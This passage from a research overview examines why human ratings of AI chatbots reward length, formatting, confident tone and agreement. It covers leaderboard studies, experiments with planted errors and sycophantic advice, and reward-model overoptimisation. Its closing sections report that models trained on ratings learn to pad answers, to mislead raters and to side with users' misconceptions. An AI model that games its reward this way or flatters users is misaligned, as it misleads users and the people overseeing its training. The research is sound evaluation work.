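An adjusted score estimates how a model would do if its answers matched its rivals' in length and formatting. Whether it measures quality better than the raw score depends on why the longer answers won. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps can make an answer both longer and more likely to be correct. Similarly, a refusal is usually short and plain, and it may lose because it doesn't help the user, but the regression can attribute part of that loss to its length. LMSYS therefore describes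 its analysis as observational and says it hopes to run randomised trials.

Arena later extended the method to emotional tone. Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji and sentiment to the features in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* because newer models seemed more expressive. Arena gave the same warning about these results, since a positive tone may also correlate with better answers.

### Bold text and varied vocabulary in a French archive

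Compar:IA, run by the French Ministry of Culture and the government's digital directorate, works much like Arena. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 French-language votes in which the visitor picked a winner. Zilinskas works for Compar:IA. The researchers reconstructed the text each visitor could see when voting, then fitted a Bradley–Terry model with added features, much as LMSYS had done. Their main analysis of formatting covers 137,113 votes on 116 models.

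The table shows how an answer's odds of winning change when it has one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival, controlling for which models wrote the answers.

| Feature | On its own | Beside other formatting | Beside formatting, length and language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
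| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | +16.8% |

Odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. Two evenly matched answers each have odds of 1, so 19% higher odds are 1.19, which gives a win rate of 1.19/2.19, or about 54%. That increase is worth about 30 points on the Elo-style scale. The 11.0% increase for bold text in the last column raises a 50% win rate to about 53%. These effects are small on any one vote, but a model that uses a lot of bold text benefits in almost every contest.

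The figures shrink from left to right because the features overlap. When a feature is tested on its own, its figure also includes the effects of whatever usually accompanies it. The last column uses only the 127,092 votes for which every measurement was available, but this smaller sample doesn't explain the drop for bold text. On those same votes, the figure for bold text was 20.4% when it was tested alongside only other formatting.

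Zilinskas and colleagues measured vocabulary variety as the share of different words within a moving window of 50 words. Unlike simpler measures, this is almost unrelated to an answer's length. The association remained between 11.7% and 13.3% when they tried another measure of variety, excluded function words, or excluded capitalised words, many of which are names. They avoid calling it richness of vocabulary because specialised terms also raise the measure. An answer to the home baker that mentions yeast, gluten and oven temperature would score higher than one that repeats general encouragement, and it might be more useful.

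Length was more strongly associated with winning among shorter answers, where one standard deviation of extra length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning, compared with 6.3% among longer answers. This may be because extra words often complete a short answer but only pad a long one, although the votes can't confirm it.

Bold text was less strongly associated with winning when visitors had exchanged more than one message with the models before voting. With every feature included in the analysis, the association was 15.8% after a single message and 3.1% after several, while the figure for vocabulary variety fell only from 16.2% to 13.7%. Voters may rely less on formatting once they have seen more of each model. However, visitors choose whether to continue, so those who do may have different questions or tastes.

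### Adjusted rankings and outside tests

Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. Of two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places, and the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43. Changes were just as large on Compar:IA's public leaderboard, which applies its own style control by default. In July 2026, turning it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th.

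Expecting GPT-5.3 to lead isn't independent evidence that the new order is better, so Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with tests that don't use votes. If style control mainly removed bias, we might expect the adjusted ranking to agree better with these tests. For the 38 models that also appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the rank correlation fell from 0.717 for the raw ranking to 0.703 after adjusting for formatting and 0.635 after adjusting for everything.

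Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation on each of seven outside tests, but each difference was small enough to be due to chance. The full adjustment lowered it on all but one, a programming test with only ten matching models. The comparison with Epoch's index leaves out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium 2508, so it can't show whether their large moves were corrections.

These results have two possible explanations. Voters may like formatting regardless of content, in which case the adjustment removes a bias, or stronger models may organise their answers better, in which case it also removes information about quality. Models that format more do have higher raw ratings, with a correlation of 0.60, but both explanations predict this because the ratings come from the same votes. Controlling for which model wrote each answer removes stable differences between models, but it doesn't settle the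 question either, because the same model may use more bold text when it has more to say.

The outside tests are also limited as a standard of quality because they mostly consist of scientific, mathematical or programming problems with checkable answers. A ranking could get better at identifying clear everyday advice without agreeing more closely with these tests. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings together and describing the adjustment as a choice. To tell the explanations apart, they propose changing how an answer is presented while keeping its content fixed.

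### Unchanged models and harsher verdicts

Choosing between two answers requires only a relative judgement. Arena voters can also make an absolute one by clicking "both are bad", which rejects even the better answer. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, used these clicks to test whether voters' standards change over time. They studied 1,260,967 votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of frozen models, meaning models whose versions stay fixed, such as dated commercial releases and models with published weights.

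Chen and colleagues compared each pair of models only with itself at other dates and found that the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. These votes made up 17.1% of the total over the whole period. The share rose in all 14 pairs that voters judged often in both 2023 and 2024, going from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Voters' choices of the better model were much more stable. In 2024, when voters cast 92% of these votes, the stronger model's share of votes for a winner showed no trend, while "both are bad" rose by 1.91 points a month. The stronger model's share fell during the first months, in 2023, but that evidence is weaker because it comes from fewer votes on a small set of early models.

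Chen and colleagues model a voter as rejecting both answers when the quality of the better one, as the voter perceives it, falls below a threshold $r$:

$$\max(q_A, q_B) < r$$

If the models don't change, rejections can rise because voters raise their threshold or notice more faults. Harder prompts or a new page design can also raise them. But rejections still rose by 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts, and they kept rising in the periods between changes to the voting page. When the researchers followed the same voters over time, rejections rose by 1.90 points a month. For each month later that a new voter arrived, the chance that their first recorded vote was "both are bad" was 1.25 points higher.

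By August 2024, the average model on the site would have been expected to score about 78% against the average model from May 2023, yet voters rejected both answers about as often as before, in 20.6% of contests compared with 19.4%. A likely explanation is that people got used to better AI. Seeing a strong model in one contest didn't make voters harsher in the next, so any adjustment seems to have been gradual. The data don't record which other AI systems voters had used, and the models improved so steadily that the effect of their improvement is hard to separate from the effects of other changes over the same months. The archive identifies voters by network address, which can cover several people.

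Chen and colleagues propose using the frozen models as reference points to correct the verdicts on a given model. They estimate how much the rate of "both are bad" verdicts rose each month among pairs that don't include that model, then subtract the rise from the model's own rate. For example, if the model's rate rose from 15% to 22% while the rate for the reference pairs rose by six points, only one point of the increase would be attributable to the model itself.

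They tested this on 18 frozen models with many votes. Before the correction, rejections rose by an average of 1.40 points a month, and the rise was significant for 17 of the models. After the correction, the average rise was 0.19 points a month, and it was significant for three. A site can therefore remove most of the drift by keeping some old models in use. It may want to publish the uncorrected figure too, since people's needs may have grown.

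The drift matters most when a developer uses absolute ratings from different dates. An answer labelled acceptable in 2023 might not have passed in 2024, so a training set that pools both years mixes two standards. Thumbs-down clicks are also absolute judgements, so a rise in them doesn't by itself show that a product got worse.

Rankings aren't completely protected either. Chen and colleagues' ratings count "both are bad" as half a win for each model. Suppose the stronger model keeps winning 66.5% of the votes with a winner, but the share of such votes falls from 70% to 56%, roughly the change in 2024. The gap between the two models then shrinks from about 82 Elo-style points to 65.

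### How few votes can change first place

When models' scores are close, a few votes can change their order on a leaderboard. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change which model ranked first. They estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the ranking to confirm the result. In an Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, removing two made the top two models, both preview versions of GPT-4, swap places.

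Both votes were unexpected losses to models ranked 43rd and 45th. In a Bradley–Terry model, a result affects a score in proportion to how unexpected it was. Suppose a model has 5,000 votes, mostly against evenly matched rivals, and has lost twice to models it had a 90% chance of beating. Removing those two losses would raise its score by about a quarter of an Elo-style point, while the 95% confidence interval extends about ten points either way. A quarter-point lead predicts a win rate of 50.04%. If two votes decide first place, the leaders are practically tied, and their order gives a user almost no reason to choose one over the other.

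Close contests elsewhere are just as fragile. Removing 17 games from a dataset of 109,892 NBA games changed the top team. Confidence intervals reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Huang and colleagues found arenas where one model held the sole lead in a ranking based on intervals until they removed a small share of the votes. In The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, Tamara Broderick, one of the researchers, notes that an influential vote might be a misclick.

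MT-bench, which uses 80 prepared questions and expert judges, was much less sensitive. Changing its leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.74%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the expert judges and carefully designed questions probably explain this. But MT-bench compares only six models, and their analysis links fragility to small gaps between scores. With a language model as judge instead of experts, changing the leader still required removing 1.67% of votes, far more than in any of the crowd-voted arenas they tested. The choice of questions and models may therefore explain much of the difference.

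Careless voting is another source of error. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) replaced some of about 55,000 Arena votes with random ones. When 10% of the votes were random, one of their three test models rose from 39th to 34th, another fell from 36th to 41st, and the third stayed at 21st. All three were well below the top, and together they appeared in fewer than 10% of the comparisons.

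Random votes pull every win rate towards 50% but don't favour any particular model. If 10% of votes are random, a 64% win rate becomes 62.6%, and a 100-point gap shrinks to about 90. Chance among closely ranked models is therefore the best explanation for the two five-place moves, which went in opposite directions. Careless voters who always picked the answer with more bold text would do more lasting damage, because their errors would not cancel out as votes accumulated.

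Nobody knows how many Arena votes are careless, and Zhao and colleagues explain why it is hard to find out. They asked four committed computer science students to judge answers to open-ended questions on five criteria, such as reasoning and writing style, with no time limit. The students' agreement was low, with a kappa of at most 0.27. If careful raters disagree this much, a site can't identify careless voters just by looking for unusual votes.

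When models nearly tie, a developer can sensibly treat them as equal and choose on other grounds, such as cost or results on its own tasks. Reporting only the winner is especially misleading when a company has privately tested several variants, because the best of several similar scores is partly luck.

### Who votes

LMArena describes its voters as a global community of AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, but does not say how large each group is. The archive that Chen and colleagues used contains 491,867 voter identifiers, with fewer than four votes each on average. The most active 1% cast 22% of the votes on frozen pairs. About 57% of those votes were on English prompts. These figures don't show the voters' ages, education or occupations.

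Scale AI launched a rival leaderboard, SEAL Showdown, in September 2025. The company argues in *Introducing SEAL Showdown* (Gu, 2025) that existing rankings depend on hobbyists. Showdown instead draws its voters from contributors to Outlier, Scale's own platform, who can chat with leading models for free. The app occasionally asks them to compare an answer from the model they are using with one from a rival. They can decline, and according to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025), they are not paid to vote.

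Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) gives details about its voters that Arena doesn't. Their median age is 31, and 88.6% have a college degree. About 32% live in Asia, 25% in North America and 20% in Europe. Each person may have only one account, and people with fewer than 20 votes cast 95.3% of the votes. A group this educated doesn't represent the general public, though Gu calls the resulting rankings representative. The group does differ from Arena's voters in how its members joined and what they were doing when they voted.

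Both groups nevertheless prefer long, formatted answers. On Showdown, an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Scale also found that users preferred answers that took longer to load. It suggests that users may associate waiting with more careful thought, but acknowledges that an unmeasured factor could explain the pattern. After Scale adjusted for length, formatting and loading time, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth. Recruiting voters differently therefore doesn't necessarily change which features they reward, although bias is no easier to separate from quality in Scale's data than in Arena's.

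Both the voters and the questions they ask affect the ranking. Gu reports that ChatGPT led in Europe, while Gemini tied with ChatGPT and Claude among users over 50. In the technical report, versions of Claude that spent extra time reasoning did better than the standard versions on difficult prompts, but such prompts were too rare to lift them in the overall ranking. A single score hides these differences, so *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) proposes rankings designed to account for several groups.

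Outsiders can't fully check Scale's results because Scale doesn't share the votes behind them. Scale says it withholds the votes to prevent developers from tuning models to the leaderboard. Arena has published several datasets, including one of 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025, described in LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*. Publishing this data makes independent studies possible but also gives developers more material for learning what voters like.

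The harshest criticism of Arena's voters comes from Surge AI, a company that sells expert annotation and so benefits if developers lose confidence in unpaid crowds. Surge says it reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, the voter chose an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan (about 64 square inches) is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one (117 square inches).

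The example is a clear error, but Surge doesn't explain how it chose the 500 votes, who reviewed them or how it treated ties. If every vote and review had to name a winner, random votes would disagree with the reviewers half the time, so a 52% disagreement rate would mean voters did no better than chance. That would be hard to reconcile with the stable preference for stronger models that Chen and colleagues found, or with the good agreement between arena voters and experts that Chiang and colleagues reported. Without a random sample and a published method, Surge's figure can't be used to estimate how often Arena voters choose the worse answer.

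## Experiments that change one feature of an answer

Experiments can separate the effect of an answer's presentation from that of its content, which vote archives can't do. Researchers can keep the content fixed and change only the presentation, or plant errors so that they know in advance which version is worse. With the home baker's question, a researcher could split a group at random and show one half answer B as written and the other half the same text without the praise. If the half that saw the praise gives clearly higher ratings, the praise must be the cause.

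### Planted errors

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, put deliberate errors in answers to 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress. GPT-4 wrote 12 versions of each answer, and the researchers checked and edited them by hand. A version could be correct, contain minor or major factual errors, or read as if an English learner wrote it. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress. Each kind of answer had a version of about 100 words and another of about 50.

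On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, 377 workers judged 5,280 pairs of answers. Another 20 people judged 200 of the same pairs. Wu and Aji call this second group experts, but its members qualified by having a master's degree from an English-speaking country, not by specializing in the subjects. The table shows Elo scores for half of the versions, calculated from each group's choices.

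| Version | Crowd workers | Educated readers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 1138 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 1108 |
| Correct, but half as long | 970 | 1029 |

The crowd scored full-length answers with major errors 55 points above short correct ones, which predicts that the flawed answers would win about 58% of comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. Wu and Aji also conclude that judges prefer factual errors to bad grammar. The evidence for this is weaker, because the crowd scored answers with major errors and ungrammatical answers only 10 points apart, and the educated readers strongly preferred the ungrammatical ones.

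The crowd separated full-length correct answers from short ones almost as clearly as the educated readers did, by 121 points compared with 133, but it separated correct answers from those with major errors by only 66 points, compared with 270. Careless clicking could explain why the crowd's scores are so close together, but it would have shrunk all the gaps in similar proportion.

Wu and Aji then asked raters to judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. On accuracy, the crowd workers gave short correct answers 963 points and short answers with major errors 955, while the educated readers gave them 1040 and 787. The crowd workers therefore seem to have missed the errors, rather than noticed them and cared more about something else. Splitting a rating into several questions won't help if the raters don't check the facts.

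The preference for longer answers is harder to call a bias, because a 50-word answer contains less information. The educated readers shared this preference to some extent. They scored full-length answers with several minor errors (1024) about the same as short correct ones (1029). Each version appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons, though, so small gaps between scores mean little.

### Confident wording

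Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, examined why raters miss errors. They first had one group of paid workers check 900 texts, such as news summaries and how-to guides, for ten kinds of error. Another group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusals to answer were associated with the largest drop in the overall rating, and factual errors with a much smaller one.

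The researchers then varied the tone. They produced 1,500 new texts, some with a hidden instruction to write cautiously or authoritatively and others with an instruction to use simple or complex language. Crowd workers marked the errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 themselves to estimate the true error rates. They left refusals out of the main comparison.

| Tone | Factual errors marked by crowd workers | Factual errors marked by the researchers |
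|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers marked the fewest errors in the texts where the researchers found the most. In cautious texts, they flagged errors about 57% as often as the researchers did, but in authoritative texts only 9% as often. More assertive texts also received higher overall ratings, with a correlation of 0.68, though this may be because good answers sound more assertive. Complex language had no clear effect on how many factual errors the workers marked.

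The sample contained about 60 texts of each kind, so the three rates come from roughly 6, 12 and 14 errors, which are too few to show that an authoritative tone makes a model less accurate. The instructions also changed more than tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims, and the refusal rate rose from 3.5% to 24%. A cleaner test would present the same false statement with and without a phrase such as "I'm not certain, but".

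Another part of the study comes closer to changing only an answer's relevance. Some workers saw an answer that the model had written to a different question. This made the answer irrelevant but no less true, and workers had instructions to judge facts regardless of the question, but they still marked more factual errors in these answers. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall impression first and let it influence their judgement of each fault. Looking for faults also influences the overall rating, since workers who had just checked a text for errors gave overall ratings that followed those errors more closely. A developer can therefore change what a rating measures by changing what raters do beforehand.

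*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) presents the same scientific ideas in different styles and finds that style affects the judgements of language models too. Replacing human raters with AI judges may therefore keep some of the same biases.

### Advice that takes the user's side

A careful rater could catch an error about coffee by looking it up. Personal advice is harder to check, and the rater also has a stake in the answer. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,405 people in the United States, on how sycophantic advice affects both the rating and the rater.

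The material for two of the experiments came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers decide who was in the wrong. The researchers chose four disputes in which the forum had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not. Each participant read one dispute, imagined being the poster, and read an adviser's reply that either took the poster's side or agreed with the forum. Participants wrote a message to the other person in the dispute and answered questions about themselves and the adviser.

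In one of these experiments, with 804 people, the researchers also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like. In the other, with 801 people, an AI system always wrote the reply, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written it and others that an AI system had.

In the third experiment, 800 people each recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds of live chat. The model had hidden instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" for one group and as the opposite for the other. The instructions appear in Cheng, Lee and colleagues' preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025).

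The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after a sycophantic reply than after a critical one. The scales run from 1 to 7, except for the two kinds of trust, which run from 0 to 7.

| Measure | Reading, style varied | Reading, source varied | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
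| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Wish to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Willingness to repair combines three statements: that the participant should apologise, should do something to make things better, and should change so that it doesn't happen again. The messages participants wrote to the other person show the same effect. After a critical reply, 75% of the messages contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one.

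A warm tone didn't clearly change how right people felt or how much they wanted to make amends. Participants trusted the reply more and rated it higher if they thought a person had written it, but this belief didn't change how the reply affected their judgement of the conflict. Labelling advice as AI-generated is therefore unlikely to protect users. Many participants also described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair", so they didn't seem to realise that they were rewarding agreement.

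In the live chat, the difference in rated quality was fairly small. Its confidence interval implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings followed a normal distribution, someone from the sycophantic group would give a higher rating than someone from the critical group about 59% of the time. One rating is therefore weak evidence of whether the advice was sycophantic. But a 59% win rate corresponds to a lead of more than 60 Elo-style points, and a developer who used thousands of such ratings to choose between the two versions would consistently favour the sycophantic one.

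### Does the rating go against the rater's interest?

These experiments are the clearest evidence that people can give higher ratings to advice that harms them, but they don't fully establish it. Refusing to apologise is a mistake only if the person was in the wrong and the relationship is worth repairing. None of the three experiments has both an independent judgment of who was wrong and participants with a personal stake. The reading experiments have the forum's verdict on who was wrong, but participants were imagining someone else's dispute and had nothing to lose. In the live chat, participants discussed their own disputes, but nobody judged who was at fault, and the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous situations. The critical chatbot must have blamed some people who had behaved reasonably, and those people were right to rate it lower.

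The comparison also leaves out advice that sympathises with the user but points out what the other person may be feeling. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition because, they explain, people often read neutral replies as agreement. The difference in ratings could therefore reflect a dislike of condemnation as much as a liking for praise. If users would rate tactful criticism as highly as agreement, developers could reduce sycophancy without losing approval.

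The evidence is stronger that the advice narrowed people's view of the conflict. Sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often and were less likely to consider that person's perspective. Even someone who was in the right loses something, because people often ask for advice to learn how a dispute looks from outside. But comfort after an argument is also a benefit, and a rating of "quality" can reasonably include it.

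In a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepts the causal effect but raises questions about the study's methods. According to the blog Simanaitis Says (2026), one question concerns the human responses that Cheng and colleagues used for comparison, such as highly rated online comments. Cheng and colleagues agree in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use AI as an adviser, an editor and an assistant, and expect different amounts of agreement from each.

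The choice of baseline matters most when measuring how sycophantic ordinary chatbots are. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 AI models 2,000 forum disputes in which users had blamed the poster, and on average the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. Choosing at random between the two allowed verdicts would have given about the same result, so this figure alone can't distinguish sycophancy from poor judgement. The models also endorsed people's actions 48% more often than human advisers did on 3,027 open-ended requests for advice, which is better evidence that they lean towards agreement.

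None of this affects the central experimental result, because the advice was randomly assigned. People rated advice higher when it took their side, and that advice made them less willing to make amends. It remains uncertain how often that combination leaves them worse off.

### What people hear about a model beforehand

A rating can also change when the answer stays the same. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, gave each of 162 people one of six models, three GPT and three Claude. Before starting, each person saw a page with a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page was accurate for a third of them. Another third saw a description of a stronger model than the one they would use, so someone using GPT-3.5 might read that it was GPT-5. The rest saw a description of a weaker one.

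The participants then worked with the model on three tasks: recreating a target image, drafting a message for a job application, and inventing funny phrases to fit sets of initials. They rated the model's usefulness and intelligence before and after. Before the tasks, people who had read about a stronger model rated its intelligence 5.46 out of 7, while those who had read about a weaker one rated it 4.79. Using the model brought the two groups' ratings closer together, but Morabito and colleagues report that a gap remained after all three tasks. The main text doesn't give the size of that gap.

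The description also changed how people worked. On the task with initials, people who expected a stronger model sent more messages, but shorter ones, and submitted text closer to the model's own wording. Those who expected a weaker model wrote longer messages and worked more collaboratively. The quality of the finished work depended on the model they were actually using, and the description had no significant effect on it. However, the estimate is uncertain enough that the description's effect could be nearly as large as that of moving up a whole level of capability.

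Morabito and colleagues also found that two things predicted the change in each person's impression: whether the model had met the person's expectations, and whether the person had gained confidence in working with it. The quality of the finished work did not predict the change. For each of the two predictors, a difference of one standard deviation was associated with a change of 0.36 to 0.50 standard deviations in the impression.

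This evidence is too weak for the paper's subtitle, which claims that evaluations reflect expectations more than performance. GPT-5 graded the finished work, and its grades correlated only about 0.30 with human grades, about the same as human graders' grades did with each other. Such a noisy measure would predict impressions poorly even if people did respond to quality. People's reports that a model met their expectations also overlap with their impressions of it, so a strong link between the two is unsurprising. The random assignment supports the narrower conclusion that a model's description affects what people think of it before they use it. The pattern of later ratings suggests that a short session doesn't completely undo this effect.

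Morabito and colleagues extend their argument to leaderboards such as Arena, but their participants knew, or thought they knew, which model they were using. Arena hides model names from voters, which is the kind of blinding the paper recommends, though it works only if voters can't recognise a model from its writing. The result applies more directly to thumbs-up clicks and satisfaction surveys in products that people choose by name. If a company advertises a new version as a breakthrough, the advertisement may raise some users' ratings and lower those of others who expected more.

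### Popularity that feeds on itself

Other people's ratings can also create expectations. The classic demonstration is Music Lab, a website that Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) describe in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. More than 14,000 visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The site randomly assigned the others to one of eight parallel worlds, where they also saw how many earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world had the same songs and started with every count at zero.

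When visitors saw the counts, the most popular songs took a larger share of downloads than they did among visitors who chose independently. Different songs also became hits in different worlds, whereas the same songs would have led in every world, apart from chance differences, if visitors had ignored the counts. Both effects were stronger when the site listed the songs in order of popularity. Quality, judged by what the independent visitors downloaded, still mattered to some extent. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but songs in between could end up almost anywhere.

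A simple model shows how early luck can last. Suppose two equally good answers each start with one like, and each new reader likes one of them with a probability equal to its current share of the likes. In the long run, every split between the two is equally likely, so half of the time one answer ends up with more than three quarters of the likes. If 1,000 readers chose independently instead, each answer would almost always receive between 47% and 53% of the likes. Likes from the first process are much weaker evidence of quality than the same number of independent likes, because each one depends on the earlier ones, which violates the independence that Condorcet's theorem requires.

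When people can see earlier ratings of an AI output before adding their own, those ratings can influence theirs. This applies to public likes on AI-generated images and shared prompts, and to upvotes on chatbot answers that users post to a forum. Sorting by popularity makes this influence more likely, because people mostly see what others have already approved. A developer who trains on these counts may reward an output for being early or lucky.

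Arena votes avoid this problem because the visitor sees two new answers without any count of other people's choices. Paid raters who work separately avoid it too. Private thumbs-up clicks aren't influenced by other users' clicks, though the product's reputation can still affect them. The forum verdicts that Cheng and colleagues used are more open to influence, because Reddit readers can usually see how others have voted on a comment. Their result about how often AI models side with the poster held up when they used crowdworkers' judgements instead.

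### Short tasks and little at stake

Most of these raters had little reason to check anything. Hosking and colleagues paid workers £0.60 for each pair of answers they checked for errors, which typically came to more than £13 an hour. At that rate, a typical worker spent less than three minutes judging two answers on seven kinds of error each, including any online searches for the facts. Wu and Aji made workers wait at least 20 seconds before submitting a choice, which is enough time to read two short answers but not to verify them.

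These experiments may overstate how many errors an ordinary user would miss, because someone who plans to act on an answer has more reason to be careful. But ordinary users don't always check before they rate either. The experiments' quick, poorly checked judgements are also realistic for many of the people who supply training data, because they are paid raters much like the participants.

In the live-chat experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked about fairly minor conflicts to avoid distressing people, and paid $4 for 20 minutes. They screened out anyone who couldn't recall a conflict very similar to one of their examples, which excluded more than half of the people they recruited. The effects could be larger for a divorce or a dispute at work, because more depends on the advice, or smaller, because people are likely to consult others. Each participant also rated only one adviser. If they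 had seen sycophantic and critical replies side by side, as Arena voters would, some might have recognised the flattery, while others might have found the criticism even less appealing.

Each experiment measured ratings and intentions in a single session. Nobody checked whether participants later apologised, returned to the chatbot or regretted following its advice. A user who refuses to apologise and loses a friend may change their mind about the advice, but the developer will usually have collected the rating by then.

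## What models learn when trained on ratings

A rater's bias can pass through the reward model into the language model trained on its scores. The reward model may copy the bias, or it may learn a preference that the rater never had. Researchers can distinguish the two by comparing the reward model's scores with the rater's judgement, or with a separate standard of quality, before and after training.

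### The overoptimisation curve

Checking a reward model against its rater takes a very large number of ratings, because training keeps producing new kinds of answers. To avoid the cost of asking people, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the "gold" rater in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. The gold rater labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model, by best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold rater.

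The small reward model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Two formulas describe the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the starting model. The constant $a$ measures how much early optimisation helps, and $b$ measures how quickly the small reward model's errors reduce the gain. The values of $a$ and $b$ differ by method.

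For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.25, picking the best of 16 answers raises the gold score by 0.90. The gain peaks at 1.00 when picking the best of 147 and falls to 0.66 when picking the best of 60,000. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using selections from up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

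Larger reward models and more comparisons improved gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a reward model did little better than chance, and going over the same data four times didn't help. The KL penalty used in RLHF worked like stopping the training early. It didn't raise the gold score the model reached at a given KL distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

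These curves measure how far a small reward model departs from its rater. They can't reveal the rater's own bias, because the gold score is the standard of success. If the gold rater liked padding, a model that learned to pad would count as improved. When people supply the ratings, quality may therefore fall while their approval is still rising.

DPO and similar methods have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) took GPT-4's choices as the gold standard and found that the formula for reinforcement learning fits these methods too. More recently, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeated the gold-rater design with a rater of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. Performance rose roughly in proportion to

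$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. By this formula, letting the model move further than $\log M$ brings no benefit. Collecting more comparisons raises the limit only slowly, since going from 10,000 to a million improves the best attainable performance by about 22%.

### Length

Length is the easiest learned trait to trace because a program can count it. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) reports that, for models trained on three kinds of preference data, most of the increase in reward came from longer answers. Rewarding length alone reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over imitation training. One of the study's reward models learned from upvotes on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) describes the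 language model trained with it as producing lengthy answers of lower quality.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that penalising length during training to reduce length bias changed how win rates varied with distance from the starting model, but didn't stop overoptimisation and may have made it worse. This is probably because a model that can no longer gain by writing more exploits some other feature that the ratings reward. In the same experiments, smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as length, so results from small models may overstate the problem in large ones.

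### Agreement with the user

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether raters reward agreement. It compared three answers to questions that contained a common misconception: a persuasive one that agreed with the user, a bare correction, and a correction with a helpful explanation. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 preferred the sycophantic answer to the bare correction 95% of the time. The reward model usually preferred the helpful correction to the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it chose the sycophantic one 45% of the time. People also tended to prefer the helpful correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

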